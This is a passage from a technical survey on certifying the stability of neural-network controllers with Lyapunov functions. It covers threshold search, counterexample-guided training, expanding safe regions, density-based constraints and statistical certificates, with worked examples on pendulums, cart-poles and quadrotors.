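Yang and colleagues also applied the new condition to networks that another group had trained with the older method, one set for a pendulum and one for a path-following vehicle. The policies and V functions stayed the same, so any difference came from the condition alone. The new condition certified a larger region in both cases. Its regions met the edges of the box along whole stretches, whereas the older ones could only touch the edge at a point.

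A similar gap appears in a third example, from *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), where a neural controller holds an iron ball at a chosen height. V decreases on a set larger than any of its sublevel sets inside the region studied, and the paper concludes that the controller stabilises more states than the guarantee covers. This is plausible but not proven, because V can decrease along a trajectory that is leaving the set where the decrease has been checked.

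### The planar quadrotor

The stricter condition can make certification impossible on larger systems. Yang and colleagues trained a controller to hold a planar quadrotor at a fixed point, together with a quadratic V. The system has six state variables, and the box allowed positions up to 0.75 from the goal, tilts up to 90 degrees, velocities up to 4 and rotation rates up to 3 radians per second.

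With the older condition, gradient search kept finding counterexamples throughout training, and further training never removed them all. Yang and colleagues explain that this condition in effect requires the whole box to lie inside the region that V can certify, which is unlikely for so large a box in six dimensions. At the edge of the box, for example, the quadrotor can be on its side and falling. Its rotors then push horizontally and can't slow the fall until it has turned back toward upright.

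With the new condition, they trained a controller for the same task and formally verified it in 1.1 hours. The certified region was larger than the one for a standard linear controller with its usual quadratic V. The new condition also did better than the older one in the harder quadrotor task, where the controller has only distance readings from a laser sensor. Gradient search always found violations of the older condition. With the new condition, it soon found none during training, and the verifier completed the proof in 8.9 hours.

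The second statement removed the difficult corners of the box from the claim, so these results don't show that those corners are safe. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the verifier that proved these results, recommends the new form because checking the whole box first is "likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists".

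### Searching for the threshold

The rule names the best threshold but does not provide it, since nobody knows the full set of violating states in advance. Yang and colleagues find the threshold by bisection. If the condition holds for one threshold, it also holds for every smaller one, because a smaller threshold exempts more states. The search therefore needs only one threshold that passes and one that fails, and it can then close the gap between them:

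1. Run the verifier with an estimate of the threshold from training.
2. If it succeeds, multiply the threshold by a fixed factor until it fails. If it fails, divide until it succeeds.
3. Test the midpoint between the highest success and the lowest failure, and repeat until the two are close enough.

In the strip example with the circular V, suppose the first estimate is 3 and the factor is 2. The verifier fails at 3 and 1.5 and succeeds at 0.75. After testing seven midpoints, it has succeeded at 0.996 and failed at 1.002, and the certified area is 3.13. Of the ten runs, the six that fail can stop at the first counterexample, but the four that succeed must each cover the whole box.

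A run may also fail because the verifier's bounds are too loose or it runs out of time. Bisection treats this like a counterexample and lowers the threshold. The result is the largest threshold the verifier can prove, which may be lower than the lowest violating value of V. This is a third source of loss in the certified region, after the policy and V, and a faster or more precise verifier can recover the lost part.

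To avoid repeating long proofs, Li and colleagues built a verifier in 2025 that adjusts the thresholds during a single run. It checks the states where V lies between a small inner threshold c₁ and an outer threshold c₂, searching the pieces with the worst bounds for counterexamples. When it finds one, it raises c₁ to just above the value of V there if c₁ is the nearer threshold, and otherwise lowers c₂ to just below that value. The new range lies inside the old one, so every piece already proved remains proved. The run ends when no unproved pieces remain or the two thresholds meet.

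A successful run gives a valid proof, but the rule for choosing which threshold to move can miss a region that would pass. Suppose the program starts on the strip example with c₁ = 0.01 and c₂ = 2.5, and the first counterexample has V = 1.1. This is nearer to c₁, so the program raises c₁ to just above 1.1. The strip contains violating states at every level of V from 1 to 4, so the remaining range can't pass and the run fails, even though the range from 0.01 to just below 1 is valid. Starting with c₂ = 1.9 avoids the problem, because every counterexample is then nearer to c₂.

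Li and colleagues designed the rule for cases where this seldom matters. Training removes the large violations before the verifier runs, and they expect the remaining ones to be small and close to one of the two thresholds. In their experiments, V ranges from 0 to 1 and approaches 1 at the edge of the region. The cart-pole run ended with c₁ = 0.0068 and c₂ = 0.95, and states below c₁ made up only 0.003% of the certified region. For the planar quadrotor, where they could use only a gradient search, the thresholds were 0.096 and 0.89.

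### Certifying states beyond the training box

The size of the training box also limits the certified region, and may do so even without violations. Ledesma Martin and Pauli can lift this limit without retraining by enlarging the box ring by ring. At each step they check only the new ring, because the proof for the inner box still holds. When a ring fails, they keep the last box that passed and calculate the threshold for it.

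In the one-dimensional example, each of the four policies in the earlier table acts well in some states that training never reached. With V(x) = x² and thin rings, the procedure would stop close to the point where each policy actually stops acting well, which ranges from 1.2 for slope 4 to 3 for slope −2.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested the procedure on their pendulum and on a vehicle that follows a circular path. The vehicle's state consists of its distance from the path and its error in direction. The table compares results, averaged over five training runs, for a quadratic V and for a V that is a neural network, whose value always lies between two fixed multiples of the squared distance from the goal.

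| System | V | Box limit in training | Average limit after expansion | Certified area before | Certified area after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | network | 12 | 28.2 | 132 | 821 |
| Pendulum | quadratic | 12 | 27.2 | 60 | 324 |
| Vehicle | network | 3 | 4.0 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Vehicle | quadratic | 3 | 6.4 | 12.1 | 55.8 |

For the pendulum, the procedure took a little over two minutes per run. It stopped at an angle limit of 30 radians, and the average of 28.2 suggests that most runs reached this limit without a failure. Some of the added area could therefore still be too small. The limit can be almost five full turns because this model counts each turn as a separate state.

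The network gave the larger region on the pendulum, but on the vehicle the quadratic function carried over much better to states outside the training box. A learned V can go wrong in unfamiliar states just as a policy can, while a quadratic function keeps its shape at any distance. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers trained a separate policy with each V.

The shape of V also affected the result in a further test on the pendulum. Ledesma Martin and Pauli varied the two multiples that bound the network, training once for each setting. The expanded area was 1,511 with the tightest bounds, where the sublevel sets were nearly round, and 232 with the loosest. A long, thin sublevel set reaches the edge of the box in one direction while it is still narrow in the others, so it encloses less area.

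The pendulum is a favourable test case, because straight-line extrapolation suits its strong motor and the policy began training as a copy of a linear controller. The training states also came from a region somewhat larger than the original box, so the first rings were not entirely new to the networks. The procedure would find much less to certify on a pendulum with a weak motor, which has to swing up.

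The procedure also keeps the stricter of the two conditions, which requires V to fall at every state in a ring, so one violating state in a far corner stops the expansion in all directions. In the strip example, the expansion ends with the square from −1 to 1, where the elliptical V certifies an area of 1.57. If the engineer continued past the failed ring and used the violating states only to limit the threshold, the same policy and V would certify an area of 6.28.

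## Adding the missing states to training

In the strip example, one small area that training never visited reduced the certified region by 80%, and retraining the policy there would restore the full region. The engineer can add the missing states to the training data by training on a wider range of states before anyone knows where the policy fails, or by searching for the failures first and training on those.

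### Starting episodes from more states

The simplest change is to start episodes from a broader range of states. In Reda and colleagues' walking experiments, this produced policies that handled more situations, but it also slowed learning and lowered the final return in most tasks.

If only the return matters, a more selective choice of start states can work better. *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports results on a simulated task of arranging objects on a table. Learning was faster and performance rose by nearly 18% when episodes started from states that an optimal policy visits instead of the usual start states. The states an optimal policy visits lie close to successful runs, so the policy being trained gets little practice in the distant states that a certificate also has to cover.

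Drawing start states evenly from a large box has a different drawback, because the box may include states from which no controller can recover. In the one-dimensional system, where the next state is 1.1x + 0.1u and the push u is at most 3 in either direction, no policy can bring back a state more than 3 from the origin. If start states range from −5 to 5, 40% of the episodes cannot recover. An episode that starts at 5 is beyond 27,000 after 100 steps, even under the strongest opposing push. With the squared distance as the penalty, this episode counts as much in the average return as a hundred million episodes that start at 2 and recover. A stopping rule limits this effect, but it also cuts short recoverable episodes that move far from the origin before they return.

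*Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this problem for a walking exoskeleton that has to keep its balance after a push. Ideally, the start states would include every recoverable state, but which states are recoverable depends on the best policy, which nobody knows before training. Purely random start states are often unrecoverable or end the episode at once, and they can make learning unstable. The project instead used states from planned motions, such as standing, walking and turning, with random noise added. These are physically possible but stay fairly close to everyday movement.

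The timing of the noise also matters. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Policies from Experience and Imitation* (2016), adding noise to the start state from the first iteration severely hindered a simulated robot hand. Adding it after about ten iterations, when the hand had partly learned the task, gave much more robust controllers. A controller trained without noise dropped the object in 4 of 20 tests. However, the noise was around 2.5%, far less than the width of a typical region of interest.

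Training can also start more episodes at the points where failures are common, as in *Learning and Exploring Motor Skills with Spacetime Bounds* (2021), which teaches simulated characters to imitate recorded motions. The paper also adapts the set of start states during training, because some poses in poor recordings are impossible for the simulated body.

### Explore-Go

The machine's own motion can supply new start states too, as Witty and colleagues' random opening actions did. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, contrast their method with an earlier one, Go-Explore, which loads a novel state into the simulator at the start of each episode and explores from there. Explore-Go explores first and then practises the task, so it works without loading stored states. Each episode has four steps:

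1. Draw a number k at random between 0 and a fixed maximum K.
2. For k steps, let a separate exploration policy act. It ignores the task's reward and only looks for new states.
3. Treat the state it reaches as the start state, and let the main policy continue from there.
4. Train the main policy only on the steps after the handover. The exploration steps can train the exploration policy.

The main policy doesn't train on the exploration steps because they are a poor guide to its own returns. An algorithm such as DQN estimates an action's value partly from its estimate for the action the policy would take next. During exploration the machine often takes a different action next, so the data never correct that second estimate. After the handover, the data come from the policy's own actions. Explore-Go is also compatible with PPO, which has to learn from steps the current policy took, because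 the method changes only where those steps begin.

Weltevrede and colleagues first tried it on a small grid where the player walks to the centre from one of four start positions, each with its own background colour. On the best routes, the colour alone predicts the right move. Ordinary PPO learned all four tasks but did not reliably work with a new colour. When episodes began with up to eight random moves, PPO learned more slowly but reached about the same training performance and did much better on the new colour.

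*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the work, used a maze of four connected rooms, with 200 layouts for training and 200 others for testing. Explore-Go improved the test results of both DQN and PPO, but both needed more steps to learn, and PPO did worse on the training layouts. More exploration without the handover covered a larger share of the states than Explore-Go, but it led to less accurate estimates of future reward and worse test results.

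The results on Procgen, a set of 16 video games, were mixed. The paper's first version found no significant difference from PPO in 11 games, possible gains in three and possible losses in two. K was 200 in these experiments, so the main policy did not use about 100 steps in an average episode, if the episode lasted that long. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploration policy was weak and that many of those steps led nowhere new.

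These experiments test unfamiliar colours, room layouts and game levels, which training could not have reached. A stability certificate for a pendulum mostly concerns angles and speeds that some sequence of pushes can reach. Weltevrede and colleagues call the benefit for reachable states trivial, since training can simply include them. But in a machine with many state variables, reaching those states is hard. If the exploration policy rarely drives the pendulum through upright at high speed, Explore-Go will rarely start an episode there.

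### Feeding counterexamples back

Even with a wider range of start states, training still optimizes the average return over episodes, which a rare failure hardly changes. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined a cart-pole policy whose return was almost perfect. The policy dropped the pole or drove the cart out of bounds from 12 of 100 million sampled start states. Ordinary training would start from one of these states about once in eight million episodes.

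A verifier can search directly for states that violate the stability conditions. Counterexample-guided training adds the states it finds to the training data and repeats the check.

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, did this with an exact solver. Their policy, their V and their model of the machine are all networks of ReLU-type neurons, so the size of a violation is a piecewise linear function of the state. A mixed-integer solver, which searches over the on-off pattern of the neurons as well as the state, can find the largest violation in the whole box. The loop runs as follows:

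1. Start with a policy, a V and two sets of sample states, one for the condition that V is positive and one for the condition that V falls.
2. For each condition, solve for the state in the box with the largest violation. If neither violation is above zero, both conditions hold at every state in the box and the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, add the worst states to the sample sets, together with other violating states that the solver met on the way.
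4. Adjust the weights of the policy and V by gradient descent, to reduce the violations at the sample states until they are zero or a time limit runs out.
5. Go back to step 2.

The reward plays no part in this loop.

Dai and colleagues trained on a small box of states and enlarged it in stages, starting each stage from the networks produced by the previous one. For a pendulum, the small box took a few minutes and the largest up to three hours. For a planar quadrotor, the small box took 20 minutes and the largest a day. In simulation, the quadrotor's controller recovered from 9,996 of 10,000 random start states, compared with 8,078 for a standard linear controller.

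Exact solving becomes slow as the networks grow, so Yang and colleagues and Li and colleagues look for violations by gradient search instead. Each round is much faster, but they still have to run a verifier after training, which can take a long time. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* that repairing violations at individual states doesn't make the verifier's bounds tight, so the verifier may have to cut the box into a huge number of pieces.

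Their alternative trains on the pieces themselves. The program calculates the verifier's bound for each piece, adjusts the networks to lower it, and splits any piece that still fails. On the quadrotor with laser readings, this cut verification time to 0.8 hours, from 8.9 hours for Yang and colleagues, and the certified region was 164 times as large. By the end of training, the box consisted of about 20 million pieces. The verifier took 0.8 hours when it started from those pieces, but was still running after 12 hours when it started from the whole box.

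Training on violations alone can remove them by shrinking the claimed region. If V rises above the threshold almost everywhere, the region contains hardly any states where the conditions could fail. A falling number of counterexamples therefore does not by itself show that the policy has improved. To prevent this shrinkage, Shi and colleagues add a penalty that applies whenever too few randomly sampled states lie below the threshold.

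### Why repairs can create new violations

The slope-4 policy from the one-dimensional example shows how correcting the action at one state also changes it at others. Right of the goal, the policy computes u = −2x + 6 max(0, x − 1). At the counterexample x = 1.3 this gives −0.8, which is too weak to stop the state from growing. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the quantity it multiplies, which is 1.3 for the first weight (−2) and 0.3 for the second (6). The first weight therefore changes more than four times as much, although the second caused the failure, and it affects the action at every state right of the goal.

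An update that lowers the output at 1.3 to −1.4 changes the weights to about −2.44 and 5.90. The state at 1.3 now shrinks, but the state at 1.4 still grows, because the edge of the recoverable interval has moved only from 1.2 to 1.32. The update also changes the action at x = 1 from −2 to −2.44, although ordinary training had already settled that action. This is harmless here because a stronger push only speeds up the return. In a large network, changes like this can turn a slight decrease in V at some other state into a slight increase.

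Dai and colleagues saw signs of this. On the planar quadrotor, the violation rose and fell from round to round, which they attribute to the networks overfitting the sample states. On a quadrotor with twelve state variables, the sample-set loop had not finished after five days. A variant that uses no sample sets and directly reduces the current worst violation took 65.7 hours on average. On the pendulum, where a few samples represent the states well, the sample-set loop took 8.4 seconds and the variant took 224 seconds. They call the comparison inconclusive, and they ran the large quadrotor only three times. Their network model of that quadrotor was also fairly inaccurate, so V sometimes rose when they simulated the real equations.

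Shi and colleagues had the same problem with their own method. Further training can introduce violations in pieces that had already passed, and the program then has to split those pieces again.

The loop is most likely to fail when it starts from a poor policy. Violations are spread over much of the box, and each round finds more of them while the repairs from earlier rounds interfere with one another. Li and colleagues report that, without a good start, the counterexamples accumulate until training fails. When they skipped their first training stage and used only the counterexample loop, no controller for the cart-pole or the planar quadrotor passed any test, including those on simulated trajectories. Earlier methods therefore start from a classical linear controller or a reinforcement-learned policy. According to Li and colleagues, these starting controllers need careful tuning and knowledge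 of the particular machine.

### Training inside and outside the estimated region

Li and colleagues replace that starting point with a training stage of their own, which relies on a theorem by Zubov. For a given controller, take the trajectory x(t) that starts in state x and define

W(x) = tanh(a ∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt)

The integral adds up the distance from the goal, raised to a power p, over the whole trajectory, and a is a positive constant. For the systems in the theorem, W is below 1 if the trajectory converges, because the integral is then finite, and W is 1 if the trajectory does not converge. The region of attraction is therefore the set where W is below 1, so a V that approximates W also estimates the edge of the region.

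The program trains V to match W and trains the controller to make V fall as fast as possible. It simulates each trajectory for only a fraction of a second and uses the current V to estimate the rest, much as reinforcement learning estimates future reward.

The program also uses V to choose training states. Starting from random states, it moves one batch by gradient steps until V is below a threshold c close to 1, which puts them inside the estimated region. It moves another batch until V is as close to 1 as possible, which puts them outside. Li and colleagues explain that the program needs both, because the estimated region may collapse toward the goal if all the states are outside it, and nothing makes it grow if they are all inside.

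The training box grows along with the region:

1. Start with a small box around the goal.
2. At regular intervals, simulate trajectories from states inside the estimated region and keep those that converge.
3. Set the box to the farthest values that these trajectories reach in each state quantity, then enlarge it by a fixed factor.
4. If no trajectory converges for many rounds, enlarge the box anyway.

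The box contains whole trajectories, so a start state no longer counts as a failure merely because its trajectory swings outward before returning. For the cart-pole, the box grew from ±0.4 in all four quantities to between ±3.6 and ±13.2, depending on the quantity. Its volume increased from about 0.4 to about 48,000.

The second stage, counterexample-guided refinement, uses a gradient search to find states in the estimated region where V does not fall, then trains to reduce those violations. The data set has a fixed size and keeps only the largest violations. Other terms in the training objective hold V steady near the goal and close to 1 at the edge of the box, so that this training doesn't change the region's shape too much. Training stops when the search has found no violations for a set number of steps. On the cart-pole, the two stages together took about two hours.

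### What the sampling contributed

The cart-pole regions had an average volume of 306, and all five runs passed formal verification. In the same comparison, an older method by Shi and colleagues reached 0.93 and succeeded in one run of five. A still older method by Wu and colleagues reached 0.02.

Several things besides coverage contribute to this difference. Li and colleagues trained the controller and the certificate together, so a larger region may reflect a better policy, a better V or both. Their controllers also act in continuous time, while the earlier ones act in steps. The biggest difference is in the boxes. Shi and colleagues fixed theirs at ±1 in each quantity, a volume of 16, so even a perfect certificate would cover only a nineteenth of 306. In their own tests, they certified a volume of 1.35.

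Li and colleagues tested the effect of sampling more directly by keeping both stages and the growing box but drawing the first stage's training states at random. On the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor, none of the resulting controllers passed verification, gradient search or even simulated trajectories, whereas the full method always passed the tests it could complete. The final cart-pole region fills less than 1% of its box, so almost all random states lie outside it. Sampling the box evenly would therefore cover it but give the controller almost no examples of successful recovery.

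The full method also has a limit. On the quadrotor with twelve state quantities, even prolonged refinement did not remove all the counterexamples.

### Retraining reinforcement-learned policies

Some groups apply the loop to a policy that reinforcement learning has already trained. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a controller for a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another without exceeding a speed limit. They then retrained the controller together with a certificate, using counterexamples from an exact verifier. The certificate guarantees that the spacecraft reaches the docking area and avoids unsafe states on the way.

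To make repairs less disruptive, they added states near each counterexample to the training data and, after the first round, lowered the learning rate by a factor of 50. Training a single controller and certificate still failed as the region of start positions grew. Two of five runs succeeded for start positions within 3 metres of the target in each direction, and none succeeded within 12 hours when the limit was 4 metres.

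Chaining several controllers extended the range to 11 metres. The first brings the spacecraft to the dock from nearby, the second brings it from farther away into the first one's certified region, and so on. The fastest run for a chain of five took about 5.7 hours to train and verify. Each stage has its own networks, and training a new stage leaves the earlier networks unchanged, so the earlier proofs still hold.

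König and colleagues use counterexamples as start states for further reinforcement learning. Their policies are decision trees, trained with PPO, that choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. A counterexample to safety is a state where the failure has already happened, so training from it is useless. For the cart-pole, they trace each failure back ten steps to a state from which recovery may still be possible. Half of the new episodes start in such states and the other half in the usual ones. They then verify the retrained policy and keep it only if the proof is at least as good as before.

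A control group went through the same loop but always started from the usual states. The second task was *Mountain Car*, in which a car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb out.

| Result | Before | Counterexample starts | Usual starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: steps proved safe, average | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: average return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
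| Mountain Car: runs with a full proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain Car: average return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

Most of the improvement came from the extra training and the verifier's selection, since the control group achieved much of it too. The counterexamples mainly sped it up. On the cart-pole, two rounds with them gave as many proved steps as ten rounds without. The verifier often ran out of memory, so the counts of proved steps are lower limits. It did not prove all 200 steps for any cart-pole policy.

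Retraining gave the cart-pole policies longer proofs but a lower return. König and colleagues think this is probably because retraining episodes ended at step 200 while the return counts 500 steps, so a different set-up might avoid much of the loss. The proofs cover only a limited number of steps, and they concern safety or reaching a goal, not convergence. A decision tree is easier to repair than a neural network, because changing the action at the end of one branch affects only the states that lead there.

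Another approach leaves the trained network unchanged. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) use the counterexample loop to build a simple program that imitates the network and that a verifier can prove safe. For a pendulum, the program computes the push as −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the angular velocity. The network stays in control unless its next action would take the system out of the region where the program is provably safe, in which case the program takes over. The program never had to take over in the pendulum simulations.

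## Limiting the claim to the states that were covered

An engineer who can't fill a gap in the data can leave those states out of the claim. A certificate for the states that the data cover is useful as long as the machine stays among them, and the engineer can enlarge the certified region step by step without running the machine outside it.

### Certify, explore, certify again

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, developed such a procedure for machines whose equations the engineer knows only in part. A Gaussian process models the unknown part. For every state and action, this statistical model gives a best estimate of the next state and a margin of error, which shrinks near measurements. The procedure starts from a policy that stabilises the machine in a small region. Each round has five steps:

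1. Adjust the policy to lower its long-run cost, with a penalty wherever V might rise.
2. Find the largest threshold of V at which V still falls throughout the sublevel set, even if the model is wrong by its full margin. This set is the certified region for the round.
3. List the pairs of state and action in this region whose next state also lies in the region, again allowing for the full margin.
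4. Pick the listed pair where the model is least certain, drive the machine to that state, and measure what the action does.
5. Add the measurement to the model.

The one-dimensional system from earlier shows how the region grows. The next state is 1.1x + 0.1u, and the policy is u = −2x, limited to values between −3 and 3. Suppose the next state may also include an unknown term that is zero for x between −0.5 and 0.5 and changes by at most 0.6 per unit of x. At x = 0.6, the policy alone would move the state to 0.54, but the unknown term could be as large as 0.06, which would keep the state at 0.6. The first certified region therefore ends just short of 0.6 on each side.

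If a measurement near each end finds no extra term, the same arithmetic extends the region to 0.72. After five such rounds, the region reaches 1.49. Beyond 1.5, the push is at its maximum and the region grows more slowly, reaching 1.71 after six rounds and 2.72 after sixteen. It approaches 3, the limit for any policy in this system.

How fast the region grows depends on the assumed limit of 0.6. With a limit of 0.2, the region would at first double each round. If the true term changes faster than the engineer assumed, the certificate may be false.

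Step 1 also avoids the weighting that gives rare states little influence in ordinary reinforcement learning. The training objective is a sum over a grid of states, calculated from the model, so a state counts whether or not the machine has visited it. States far from any measurement have wide margins of error, and step 2 leaves them out of the claim.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of their method, every round's region lies inside the true region of attraction with a probability that the engineer sets. This is the probability that the model's margins contain the true dynamics at all states and actions and in all rounds at once. If they do, the certificate holds for every state in the region. The experiments used narrower margins that contain the true dynamics with high probability at each state separately, so the chance of an error somewhere in the region is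 higher.

The test system was a simulated pendulum with too little torque to recover from large angles. The mass in the starting model was too low, and the model left out friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true region, and the pendulum never fell.

### From grid points to the states between them

Step 2 has to cover infinitely many states with finitely many checks. As before, g(x) is the change in V over one step. L is the Lipschitz constant of g, the fastest rate at which g can vary between states. The checks use a grid spaced so that every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. If g is below −Lτ at a grid point, it is negative at every state within τ of that point, because it can rise by at most Lτ over that distance.

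In the one-dimensional system with V(x) = x², g is −0.19x² between −1 and 1, and its slope is at most 0.38 in absolute value. With grid points 0.01 apart, τ is 0.005 and the required margin is 0.38 × 0.005 = 0.0019. Grid points pass when they are more than 0.1 from zero, so about 200 points certify almost all states outside a small interval around zero.

For a neural policy, nobody knows the exact slope of g. Berkenkamp and colleagues bound it by

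L = L_V L_f (L_π + 1) + L_V

where L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of V, the next state and the policy. In the example they are 2, 1.1 and 2, so L is 8.6, about 23 times the true value. The same result then takes about 4,500 grid points instead of 200. A steep policy raises L and makes the check harder even if its actions are good.

The number of grid points grows even faster with dimension than the cell count given earlier. The theorem measures distance as the sum of the differences in all state quantities, so more quantities require a finer grid for the same τ. If each quantity runs from −1 to 1 and τ is 0.05, a pendulum needs 1,600 points, a cart-pole 41 million and a quadrotor with twelve quantities about 4 × 10²⁸. The program only has to calculate g at these points, without sending the machine there, but the quadrotor has far too many points for that. Berkenkamp and colleagues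 suggest refining the grid only where necessary.

### Fitting V to the safe region

A V with the wrong shape also limits exploration, because the machine may collect data only inside the certified set. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, train V to take the shape of the safe region. Their V is the sum of the squared outputs of a network that returns zero only at the goal, so V is positive everywhere else and only the decrease condition needs checking.

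In each round, the program certifies the largest sublevel set it can with the grid condition. It then simulates trajectories from states in a band just outside this set. A state whose trajectory enters the certified set is safe, because every trajectory in the set converges. Before the next round, the program trains V to be low at the safe states and high at the others, with a heavy penalty if V rises at a safe state.

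On a simulated pendulum with a linear policy and a torque limit, the certified set grew to cover most of the true region within 18 rounds. A quadratic V covered less, and a polynomial V did poorly because the method that produced it could not account for the torque limit. Growth isn't guaranteed, and the set sometimes shrank between rounds. Each round also requires simulating states that have no certificate yet. For a real machine with partly unknown dynamics, Richards and colleagues suggest simulating with the Gaussian process's best estimate of the dynamics.

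### Keeping the machine where data exist

A controller can also use the training data directly and refuse actions that lead away from them. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, combine a density model, which estimates how common each pair of state and action is in the training data, with the idea of a Lyapunov function. Let P(x, u) be the density of the data at state x and action u. A Lyapunov density model G satisfies two conditions:

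- G(x, u) ≥ −log P(x, u) for every state and action;
- after every state and action, some next action keeps G from rising.

Suppose the controller starts with G at most −log c, for a chosen density c. The second condition ensures that it can always pick actions that keep G at or below this value. The first condition ensures that the density then never falls below c, so the controller can stay among common states and actions indefinitely.

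A plain density limit can't guarantee this, and Kang and colleagues construct a case where it fails. In one version, a player starts at 0 on a line of positions from −10 to 10 and earns a reward for each step to the right. At 0, the data contain steps in both directions. From 1 to 9, they contain only steps to the right. At 10, they contain a thousand different actions, each extremely rare. A planner that plans ten steps ahead and forbids rare actions goes right, because those ten steps are all common. When it reaches 10, it has only rare actions left. G is already high for the first step to the right, because it reflects the rarest action that the player can't avoid later. The controller therefore goes left, where the data include staying still at −10.

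The machine is guaranteed to stay near its training data, but it may never reach the goal, and the policy may still act badly in common states. If G has its single lowest value at the goal, a standard construction turns it into a function that the controller can always keep from rising. The controller can then hold the machine near the goal, but this does not prove that the machine converges to it.

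How the engineer collects the data also determines how large a region a controller can stay in. On a system that spirals outward when left alone, data from random actions gave a very small region. With data from a noisy stabilising controller, the region covered most of the original high-density region.

The guarantee depends on the density estimate, which is also a trained network. If the estimate of log P is off by at most 1 everywhere and there are no other errors, the guaranteed density drops from c to about 0.37c. But the error bound has to hold at every state and action, including those without data, where the density network extrapolates just as a policy does. If the network assigns a high density to an unvisited state, the constraint allows the machine to go there.

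Training also usually discounts the future, which weakens the guarantee over time. With a discount factor of 0.99 and c = 0.01, the guaranteed density after 100 steps is only about 0.000003, even without other errors.

Kang and colleagues tested the constraint on a simulated hopping robot, a lunar lander and a glucose controller for diabetes patients. On all three, controllers using it got more reward than those using a plain density limit, a limit based on disagreement between models, or no limit. The threshold had to suit the task. With a loose threshold the hopper fell over, with a medium one it hopped to its target, and with a strict one it stayed near the data by standing still.

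### Estimating the worst state statistically

A statistical certificate accepts a small chance of being wrong in exchange for a much cheaper check. Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, estimate the largest rate at which V rises anywhere in a sublevel set, apart from a small inner set that they certify separately. If the estimate, with an allowance for error, is negative, they accept the set:

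1. Start many searches at random states. Each climbs toward higher rates of change in V, with random kicks so that it does not settle too early.
2. Divide the searches into groups and keep only the largest value from each.
3. Fit a curve from extreme-value theory to these maxima. For a quantity with an upper limit and an ordinary peak, the curve has a finite end point, which estimates the true maximum.
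4. Refit the curve to random resamples of the maxima to get an upper confidence bound on the end point.
5. Accept the set if this bound is below zero and the curve fits the data, then try a larger set.

SCORE was tested on the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, a system with two state variables and a known region of attraction. An exact method certified 95% of the region with a polynomial V. With the same V, SCORE certified 83% at a confidence level of 99%. With its own simpler V, it certified only 37%, so most of the gap between 95% and 37% came from the choice of V.

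SCORE also accepted a system with 500 state variables within ten minutes, at a nominal confidence of 99.99%, while the exact methods reached between 2 and 20 variables in the same time. But the large system was linear, so scaling a start state just scales its whole trajectory. Such a system can't contain an isolated pocket of states where a policy fails, which may occur among states the policy never visited in training. Zanotta and colleagues did not test a neural policy.

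If the assumptions hold, about 99% of repeated runs, each with new random samples, would give a bound above the true maximum. The 99% is not the share of states at which V falls. When the procedure accepts correctly, V falls at every state in the set, but a wrong acceptance may leave any number of states where it does not.

The main assumption is that the searches explore the region well enough. Zanotta and colleagues say finite runs cannot generally establish this. Suppose one search in a million would enter a narrow pocket of violating states. A run with 10,000 searches then misses the pocket 99% of the time, and the fitted curve describes a different, lower peak. The stated confidence level doesn't account for this risk.

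The estimate is also sensitive to small fitting errors when the state has many dimensions. According to their theorem, the curve's shape parameter for an ordinary smooth peak is −2 divided by the number of state variables, which is −0.004 for 500 variables. The end point then lies 250 times the curve's spread above its centre. A fitted value of −0.008 would halve that distance.

### A small violating area can catch many trajectories

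Other statistical certificates bound the share of states that violate a condition. *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (2025), on learned robot motions, checks V at random states and bounds the probability that a new random state violates the conditions by more than a set amount. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a certificate on sampled states so that the conditions hold everywhere in the region except a small part, whose volume shrinks with more samples. But its guarantee that the machine reaches its target and avoids danger requires the conditions to hold in that part too.

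The two-dimensional example shows why the exception matters. The region is the square from −2 to 2, and the closed loop multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step. Suppose the policy instead holds the state still, but only in one patch, where x₁ is between −0.1 and 0.1 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.2. The patch covers 0.125% of the square, but it lies close to the goal, so trajectories from almost a quarter of the square enter it and stop.

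By the earlier 3/N bound, finding no violations in 2,400 random states would support the claim that at most 0.125% of states violate the condition. That claim would be true even though nearly a quarter of all starting states lead to failure. Simulating twenty trajectories from random starting states would almost certainly reveal such failures. This test can miss a failure that affects only a few starting states, but it directly measures the share that fail.

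Probability has another meaning when the machine itself is subject to random noise. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) gives each start state its own lower bound on the probability of convergence. A bound of 95% means that at least 95% of runs from that state converge, regardless of what happens from other states.

### Approving or rejecting whole policies

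*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses statistics to decide whether a trained policy should be put into use. The tests were run on simulations of a paper mill and of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem from chemical engineering. The program searches over stress conditions such as sensor noise, delay and drift, rather than over states. It scores each simulated run on rule violations, rare bad outcomes and recovery time, and counts a score below 0.8 as a failure.

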